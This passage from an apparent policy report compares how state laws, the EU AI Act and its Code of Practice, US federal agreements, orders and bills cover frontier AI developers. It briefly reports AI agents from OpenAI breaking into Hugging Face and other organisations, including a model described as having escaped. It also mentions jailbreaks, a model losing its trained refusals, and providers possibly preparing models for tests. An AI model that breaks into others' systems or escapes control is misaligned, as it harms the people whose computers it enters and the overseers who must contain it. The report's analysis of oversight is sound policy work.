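Companies can also capture a regulator by weakening its rules. New York cut its maximum penalties by 90% and dropped independent audits, which fits pressure for weak rules better than a plot to burden competitors. Not everyone who favours lighter regulation opposes these laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

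Legislators usually respond to both worries with tiers and exemptions, which do protect small companies. Each one also reduces coverage, but legislators could often narrow an exemption without removing it.

| Limit or exemption | Coverage it gives up | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| No duties below 10²⁶ operations | Efficient models with dangerous capabilities | Let a regulator add a model after an independent capability test |
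| Fine-tuners count only the compute they use | Frontier models whose safeguards someone has removed | Require a report from anyone who releases such a version |
| Full duties only above $500 million in revenue | Risk assessments from well-funded start-ups | Count research spending as well as revenue |
| Fines only for large developers | An effective penalty when a small developer hides an incident | Scale the fine to the company's size |
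| Public reports only on release | Public knowledge of internal models | Require confidential notice when heavy internal use begins |
| Academic research at New York's universities | Very little, since universities rarely train models this large | Apply the exemption only below the compute line |

The narrower versions would have drawbacks too. A regulator that can add models by capability would need testers, and companies just below the threshold would no longer know in advance whether the law applied to them. A rule for fine-tuners could also cover thousands of hobbyists, unless it applied only to models above a certain capability.

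The start-up would be the cheapest to cover. Legislators could require it to publish a risk assessment for each frontier model while exempting it from the yearly audit and registration fees. If an assessment cost $1 million, it would add about 0.4% to the cost of the start-up's training run. The foreign laboratory is much harder to cover, because lowering the threshold to 5 × 10²⁵ operations would include its current model but not a more efficient successor that needed only 4 × 10²⁵.

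## How does the European Union cover every provider on its market?

The European Union's AI Act would cover the foreign laboratory that the three state laws miss, because its duties apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. The strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ operations of training compute, a tenth of the American threshold. At the prices assumed earlier, that much compute costs about $14 million, so the rules also reach companies well behind the frontier.

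The duties apply to the provider, the company that places a model on the EU market under its own name. A company does this when it first supplies the model there in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Selling access over the internet and posting the weights for download both count. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

### From a training run to legal duties

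The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives biological weapons, hacking and loss of control as examples.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or of learning that it will. For example, a planned 100-day training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations at a steady pace would pass the threshold on day 20, but the two weeks would start earlier, when the developer learned that the run would pass it.

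When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The provider has to support this claim, and if the Commission isn't convinced, the model stays classified as having systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It considers factors including the model's size, its scores on capability tests and its number of users. This could cover a small, efficient model such as o1-mini, but only if somebody notices it, because the compute rule doesn't require its provider to notify the Commission. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

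Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. But the provider doesn't need approval before releasing the model.

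A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, in writing, before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the provider breaks its obligations, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the AI Office someone it can contact inside the EU, but the representative can't make the model safer.

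Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation requirements and don't need to appoint a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have longer to comply, until August 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

If the four invented developers all offered their models in the EU, the Act would cover three of them in full.

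| Developer | State laws | EU safety duties |
|---|---|---|
| Large US laboratory: 5 × 10²⁶ operations, $20 billion revenue | All duties | All duties |
| Start-up: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $30 million revenue | Basic duties, no fines | All duties, with fines |
| Fine-tuner: adds 2 × 10²⁴ operations to another company's model | None, or probably none | Probably none |
| Foreign laboratory: 6 × 10²⁵ operations, open weights | None | All duties |

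The fine-tuner is still not covered. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that alters a model generally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than it takes to train away a model's refusals. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the fine-tuner would have to use fifty times as much compute as it did to qualify.

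### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short and may leave a provider unsure how much testing is enough. The Commission's Code of Practice, released in July 2025, gives a detailed answer in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only providers of models with systemic risk need the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* stresses that the Code adds no binding duties to those in the Act. Following the Code gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the law.

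The safety chapter comes close to requiring a safety case. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to send the AI Office a report before placing a model on the market. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include every relevant test result, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that the AI Office can check the scoring. But each company defines what counts as acceptable, as it does in its own safety framework.

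The number of signatories is hard to establish. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 at the start, and the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 in February. On September 9, 2026, the Commission's list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, with a warning that some might not appear immediately. Of the eleven leading developers in the earlier table, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

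The Act still binds a provider that doesn't sign. Suppose Moonshot offers Europeans a new open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It must then do the following:

1. Notify the Commission within the two-week limit, with any argument that the model poses no systemic risk.
2. Appoint a representative in the EU before the release.
3. Prepare the documents that every provider owes.
4. Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, using methods of its own choice.
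5. Show the AI Office that these methods are adequate. The guidelines suggest comparing them with the Code, measure by measure, and explaining the gaps.

Under the guidelines, non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The Commission may count a signatory's commitments in the company's favour when it sets a fine. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign providers, confirms in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed or to comply with the three chapters another way.

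Whether a company has signed the Code is a poor guide to how careful it is. Eight outside firms tested Meta's model before broad internal use, although Meta hasn't signed. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of outside testing at Mistral, which has signed. Mistral may have given the AI Office reports that nobody else has seen, since the Code doesn't always require companies to publish even a summary.

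### Can assurance of one model stand in for another?

Article 55 doesn't explicitly require outside testers, but the Code does. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the rule that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", as well as the company's own staff, must test a model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what these evaluators should have access to, including the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

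Outside evaluators must also get free access after the release. If they follow certain rules, the company can't retaliate against them, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. That would improve on the practices described earlier, where developers often controlled what the public learned from outside tests.

The requirement for outside testers has two exceptions. One applies when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a reasonable search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few evaluators, companies may need this exception most when several release models at once. The AI Office would have to distinguish honest searches that failed from those that failed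 because the company offered evaluators poor terms.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have passed the full risk assessment. The new model must pose no materially different danger and score no higher on quick capability tests, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The company must also not know of any difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk.

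Assurance of one model can therefore replace part of the assurance of another, but only for the same kind of risk. A new model could qualify for biology and still need outside testers for hacking. The company also has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that qualifying can also remove the duty to publish summaries, in which case outsiders would have less chance of spotting a bad comparison.

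GPT-6.2 Astra shows how such a comparison could fail. It scored slightly below its predecessor on evading DNA screening, so on that test alone it looked no more dangerous, yet an early variant had lost almost all of its trained refusals. A company that knew this couldn't honestly have used the exception. But OpenAI seems to have learned it from SecureBio, which a company using the exception wouldn't have hired. Quick refusal tests on both models, with the classifiers off, would have revealed the problem.

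Small changes could also add up. Suppose a company compares each release only with the previous one, and each time dismisses a two-point increase on a dangerous task as minor. Five releases later, its model will score ten points above the only one that outsiders have tested. Comparing every release with the tested model would prevent this.

A company can usually make this comparison only with its own models, because it must know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards in enough detail. OpenAI doesn't know how Anthropic built Claude, so it couldn't use Anthropic's assurance of Claude this way. Another company's open-weight model might qualify if its developer had also published enough about its training and safeguards, but the weights alone would probably not be enough.

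Another exemption in the safety chapter depends on what other companies release. A signatory doesn't have to follow the Code's security measures for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But it also means that when one developer publishes its weights, it can remove the security requirements for other developers' older models. If open-weight models keep reaching the level of closed ones within 4 to 7 months, as AISI found for hacking, many closed models will qualify for the exemption while they are still on sale.

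### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The large laboratory with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation under the state laws. For companies with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, which is around half of the start-up's yearly revenue.

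Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can also demand access to a model's weights, its source code and everything the provider's own employees can see. It can make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the provider to prepare the model for the test. In an urgent case, if the Commission has preliminary evidence of a violation, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

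| Power | Publicly known use by December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request information | First requests on August 24, with more to OpenAI and Anthropic since |
| Evaluate a model, directly or through appointed experts | None |
| Order safety measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Open formal proceedings | None, but reportedly in preparation against OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Fine a provider | None |

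Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received the first requests, which covered security, outside evaluators and monitoring after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She didn't name them. She said other developers hadn't received these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

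The known safety cases concern the summer's break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

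On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. None of these reports mentions a similar case against Meta, although Meta confirmed the same kind of incident at Irregular. Meta may have answered the Commission's questions earlier or better.

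xAI is not an exception to this record. The Commission did open an investigation of X over its Grok tool in January 2026, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that it used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms.

### Where coverage stops

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. By the earlier estimate, testing every major release from eleven developers would take about 48 full-time testers, and the safety unit also has to read reports, investigate incidents and write guidance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a policy group, for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models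 by 2030.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate models. When it chooses them, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This protects the experts' independence but counts against most of the commercial testers who know these models best.

The AI Office has few staff, so it depends largely on what providers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and others point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. If a developer used 2 × 10²⁵ operations and reported 9 × 10²⁴, its model would appear to fall below the threshold. To catch this, the AI Office would need records of what chips the developer used and for how long. Pour Demain and the others ask the EU to build the capacity to check such claims and providers' test results.

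A company can also keep a model out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product there, the guidelines treat the second company as the provider. This closes a loophole, but that company may know too little about the model to assess its risks. Withholding a model also doesn't protect Europeans from someone elsewhere who uses it to attack a European hospital. The Commission can't demand access to a model outside its jurisdiction.

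Before August, the Commission had to rely on companies to offer access even to models on its market. By early June, OpenAI had offered it access to its newest model and Anthropic had not, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. The Commission still depends on such offers for models that a company hasn't placed on the market.

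It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, especially abroad. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that this creates a structural gap, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing and not meant for release. Lawyers quoted in October also doubted that the Act covers the testing stage.

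But there are arguments that the rules also apply to development and some internal use. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Signatories of the Code have promised to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. The guidelines also count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally and needs it to provide a service to others. A model that screens customers' requests would probably qualify, while one that only helps with research probably wouldn't. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

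Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, though OpenAI may have done so only as a precaution. The Commission's argument is stronger if the model that escaped, or a closely related one, later went on sale in Europe, because the provider then had to assess risks from the model's development. The argument is much weaker for a model that stays inside an American laboratory. If a company has never offered any model in the EU, the Act gives the Commission no power over it, even if the company's AI agents break into European computers.

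## How has the United States government dealt with competing developers?

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. The government has dealt with frontier developers a few at a time, through testing agreements, an executive order, an export directive and a one-page pledge. Each reached a different group of companies, and only the directive forced a company to do anything.

### Testing agreements

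In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements allowing the US AI Safety Institute to examine their major new models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, the institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, adds that CAISI had renegotiated its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a spokesperson confirmed both were still running.

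The tests cover abilities and risks that matter for national security. Developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies can take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators could compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons.

If CAISI finds a problem, the developer decides what to do about it. NIST describes the results as "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement doesn't give CAISI the power to delay a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements didn't provide for public reporting on the tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether CAISI found the same weakness at two companies, or whether only one of them fixed it.

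The announced agreements cover five of the eleven leading developers. Of the other six, only Meta and Amazon are American. CAISI can test some models without an agreement, and it has published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. But it can do this only after release, when it is too late to keep the weights from the public.

### An executive order with a secret threshold

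On May 21, 2026, President Trump rejected an executive order on AI and cybersecurity hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump signed a weaker version on June 2.

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is also known as Executive Order 14409. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

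1. The government tests a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

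Every step depends on the developer's consent. The order rules out using this process to require a licence or pre-release approval. It also covers only hacking, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but average at hacking would not qualify.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. Developers have some reason to decline, because a company that joins may lose several weeks to its closest rival if that rival doesn't join. Thirty days is more than 40% of the ten weeks between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though a company can use some of the thirty days for other preparations.

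The secret threshold makes it hard to know whether the government treats competitors equally. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, and developer A's model solves 62 while developer B's solves 58. A public threshold of 60 would cover A and not B, and both companies could check the decision. With a secret threshold, an official who had seen the scores could exempt A by choosing 65, or cover both by choosing 55, and nobody outside the process would know.

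Chance could also lead honest officials to treat equal models differently. If two models each have a 60% chance of solving each task, each has a roughly even chance of reaching a threshold of 60 out of 100. About half the time, the threshold would cover only one of them. A company that knew the threshold and its own score could ask for a second test. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but it doesn't entitle developers to see them.

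The government has good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Developers could otherwise train their models on them, and foreign governments could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. Neither requires the government to hide how it treats each company. It could publish how many of each developer's models it had tested and covered, and let outside experts with security clearance check that it had used the same threshold for every developer.

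The choice of trusted partners has a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the order sets no criteria for choosing them, and wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Without these, a bank that gets a model for finding flaws in its software a month later than another bank has no rule to appeal to. Being on the list may also be worth money to developers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that giving the government early access could help a company win contracts.

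The order also creates a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes. Participation is also voluntary, but the clearinghouse could protect people even from models whose developers never join, because no attacker can exploit a flaw once it is fixed.

### The directive against Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "by any foreign national", including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. RUSI reports that the company cut off all its customers, including Americans, to avoid the difficulties of complying.

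The directive cited "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It arose from a dispute about a jailbreak, which the government regarded as a security flaw that adversaries might exploit, though Anthropic disagreed. After a meeting at the G7 summit in France, the White House and the company were working on a framework for judging how severe such flaws are, which suggests that they had not agreed on a scale when Lutnick sent the letter.

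The directive did not keep Anthropic's later models off the market. By November the company was offering their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

The government doesn't seem to have held comparable models from rival developers to the same standard. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both stood out in AISI's hacking tests that spring. Yet the government asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, but gave Anthropic an order. There is no public sign that it restricted any model from Google or xAI.

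Some of this difference may be justified. Fable 5 was already on sale, whereas a request may be enough for an unreleased model. Google's and xAI's models may also have been less capable at hacking. But to show that the difference is justified, the government would need to apply the same rule to every developer, such as restricting any model that exceeds a set level of hacking ability and whose safeguards fail after less than a set amount of effort. A rule based only on ease of jailbreaking would not have singled out Anthropic, whose safeguards held in FAR.AI's July test, and one based only on hacking ability would probably have covered OpenAI too. A rule using both might have singled out Fable 5, but the government has not published evidence of this.

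Anthropic had already argued with this administration's Defense Department over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government had then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic had sued. RUSI concludes that Washington singled the company out to demonstrate its power over AI developers. The public record can't prove this, but the way the dispute eased is consistent with it. After the G7 meeting, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, without pointing to any test of its models.

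The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress examine how the directive affects companies' willingness to cooperate. It could make them more willing, since a company that refuses a voluntary review now knows what the government might do instead. It could also make them more secretive. Anthropic had widely publicised Mythos's hacking ability, and if the government acts against the company that describes its model's dangers most openly, other companies have a reason to disclose less about theirs.

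### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, after a run of safety failures that included the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, President Trump invited the heads of the largest technology companies to lunch. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

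Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came up with the idea for the accord and circulated a draft before the lunch, according to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026), which cites Semafor and Politico. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support, and he and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

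The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". These are technical safety controls, an internal team that monitors safety, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord originally set no dates, and it has no penalties.

The dates came on December 3, after the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them:

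| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

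The companies had four weeks to find an auditor but no deadline for finishing the audit. One company could give its auditor several months and access to internal records, another could pay for a two-week review of its published documents, and both would meet the December deadline. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, as it already does in its safety framework.

Six companies hiring at the same time will also strain the supply of auditors. If a proper audit takes ten people eight weeks, as assumed earlier, auditing all six companies at once would take 60 people, more than four times the staff that the audit non-profit AVERI was planning for. The first audits will probably be slow or shallow, unless the companies turn to large consultancies with little experience of frontier models.

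### Which developers each step reached

The next table compares the federal steps for the eleven leading developers. It leaves out the executive order because neither the threshold nor the list of covered models is public.

| Developer | Announced testing agreement with CAISI | Known restriction in summer 2026 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Since 2024 | Request to hold back GPT-5.6 | Signed |
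| Anthropic | Since 2024 | Order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Signed |
| Google | Since May 2026 | None | Signed |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Since May 2026 | None | Signed |
| Microsoft | Since May 2026 | None | Attended, did not sign |
| Meta | None | None | Signed |
| Amazon | None | None | Attended, did not sign |
| Mistral, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba | None | None | Did not sign |

Nvidia, the sixth signatory, mainly makes chips, so the accord covers only five of the eleven developers. Four companies have both signed the accord and agreed to testing. Amazon is the only American company that has done neither, and it has just released the open-weight Ergo. Ergo is probably less dangerous than the leading closed models because it is less capable. But even if it had been more capable, the federal arrangements would have let Amazon release it without telling CAISI.

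### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would impose mandatory duties on companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and later a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the original version, which Obernolte introduced on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows it still in committee. Another Targeted News Service release reports that Trahan published a summary of a revised version in November, with the full text to follow.

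*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the current versions. All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER column below adds details from the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and the revision may change those details.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
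|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers | Developers of advanced models | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations with a federal licence, at the biggest companies |
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary | The regulator, because every release needs its approval | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
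| When duties begin | Emergency powers almost at once, most duties after 18 months | Before each release, once in force | Federal rules within 180 days, published frameworks and audits after a year |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain (the July text would have overridden them) |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, which would close much of the gap that state laws leave. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow and require a set level of human oversight. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. Under such a rule, the organisations that OpenAI's agents broke into would presumably have a clear claim for damages.

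Its main weakness is that most of the duties would not begin for 18 months. At the earlier estimate of 44 major releases a year, developers would release about 66 models in that time. The emergency powers would already apply, but the government would have to learn of a danger without the evaluators who are supposed to find it.

The MONITOR Act would require approval for every release. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress should require independent monitors at all AI companies (Schiff, 2026). Licensing formally treats competitors equally, because none can sell a model without a licence, but it gives the most power to whoever grants the licences. With 44 releases a year, the regulator would make a decision almost every week, and a friendly company could benefit just from a faster answer. Published deadlines for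 these decisions would reduce that risk.

### How the FRONTIER Act would sort developers

The FRONTIER Act divides companies into three tiers. The basic tier uses the same compute threshold as the state laws. A "large" frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, counting its affiliates. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

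According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, every frontier developer must publish its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Large developers must also have a safety framework and a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large ones also need a licensed verifier to check continuously whether their protections are good enough. Companies can be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation under the state laws.

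These tiers would work better than the state laws for the hypothetical start-up, which spends $840 million a year and takes in $30 million. In its first year, it would be an ordinary frontier developer but would already have to publish risk assessments. After a second year, with a total of $60 million in revenue and nearly $1.7 billion in spending, it would count as a large one. A company with no revenue would never reach that tier, however much it spent, because the bill requires both revenue and spending.

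The fine-tuner would probably be exempt again, since it hasn't used enough computing power of its own. The foreign laboratory, whose model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, would probably be exempt too. The bill lets the regulator raise the thresholds as computing gets cheaper but not lower them. If a developer found a way to build a dangerous model with half the computing power, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

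The bill also lets the acceptable level of risk depend on a model's benefits, by treating protections as adequate if the expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. If two companies' models carried the same small chance of helping someone build a biological weapon, but one had a hundred times as many paying users, the popular model could pass while the other failed. This may be reasonable for society as a whole, but it would favour companies that are already ahead.

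Verifiers could also treat competitors differently, because each applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods. To counter this, the bill requires the regulator to approve those benchmarks and methods. A verifier must also lose its licence if a model it has passed turns out to lack adequate protections, unless it had warned the developer of the problem and been ignored. This gives verifiers a strong reason not to attract customers by being lenient.

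Of the bill's provisions, the emergency powers would have changed the dispute over Fable 5 the most. The commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California's law does. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

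This would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. Lutnick would have needed to put the case against Fable 5 in writing and to meet the same test before restricting an OpenAI model. An administration might still avoid these requirements by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Only the SAFE AI Act currently has sponsors from both parties, because Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

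All three bills also depend on methods that testers are still developing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, arguing that the blueprint's most important requirements, including audits and tests for severe risks, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Congress could start with duties that need no new science, such as reporting incidents and giving testers access, and add pass marks as the tests improve.

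### Voluntary action or a law for everyone

In September 2026, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Such rules could protect it from less careful rivals, and it might also prefer one federal standard to several state laws. However, a law that covers every developer can still require little of them. Anthropic also wants legislation, but a draft bill it had been showing to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping a dangerous release legally harder.

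The administration's first argument for voluntary action is about innovation. The June order attributes America's lead in AI to the talent of its industry and the government's refusal to burden it with regulation. At the September lunch, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei, who also signed, stressed that it was only a start.

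Speed is a better argument for voluntary action. The accord went from an idea at a state dinner to a deadline for hiring auditors in just over three months, while most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would begin 18 months after Congress passed it. A law that specified tests could be out of date before it took effect. NIST describes the testing agreements as flexible enough to keep up with rapid progress in AI.

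But voluntary arrangements reach only the companies that agree to them, and the administration has already shown that it will use compulsion when it is worried enough. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licences as a formal version of what the administration now does in practice. A company therefore faces some risk of an order with or without a law, but a law would at least let it read the conditions in advance and see whether its competitors had to meet them.

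The administration could also use voluntary commitments to prepare for a law. If the six companies publish what their auditors were allowed to see, Congress will have a realistic basis for deciding what to require of Microsoft, Amazon and the rest. The accord refers to possible future "laws or regulations". For now, if one of the six has no auditor on January 1, the government can criticise it publicly or pressure it in other ways, but can't fine it for breaking the accord.

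## What can a country do about models developed elsewhere?

Of the eleven leading developers listed earlier, seven are American, three are Chinese and one is French, so for most governments all of them are foreign. The United Kingdom is better placed than most, because its AISI is unusually well funded and Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. But the UK has no law on frontier AI safety, so AISI gets access to an unreleased closed model only if the developer offers it.

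### Testing by agreement

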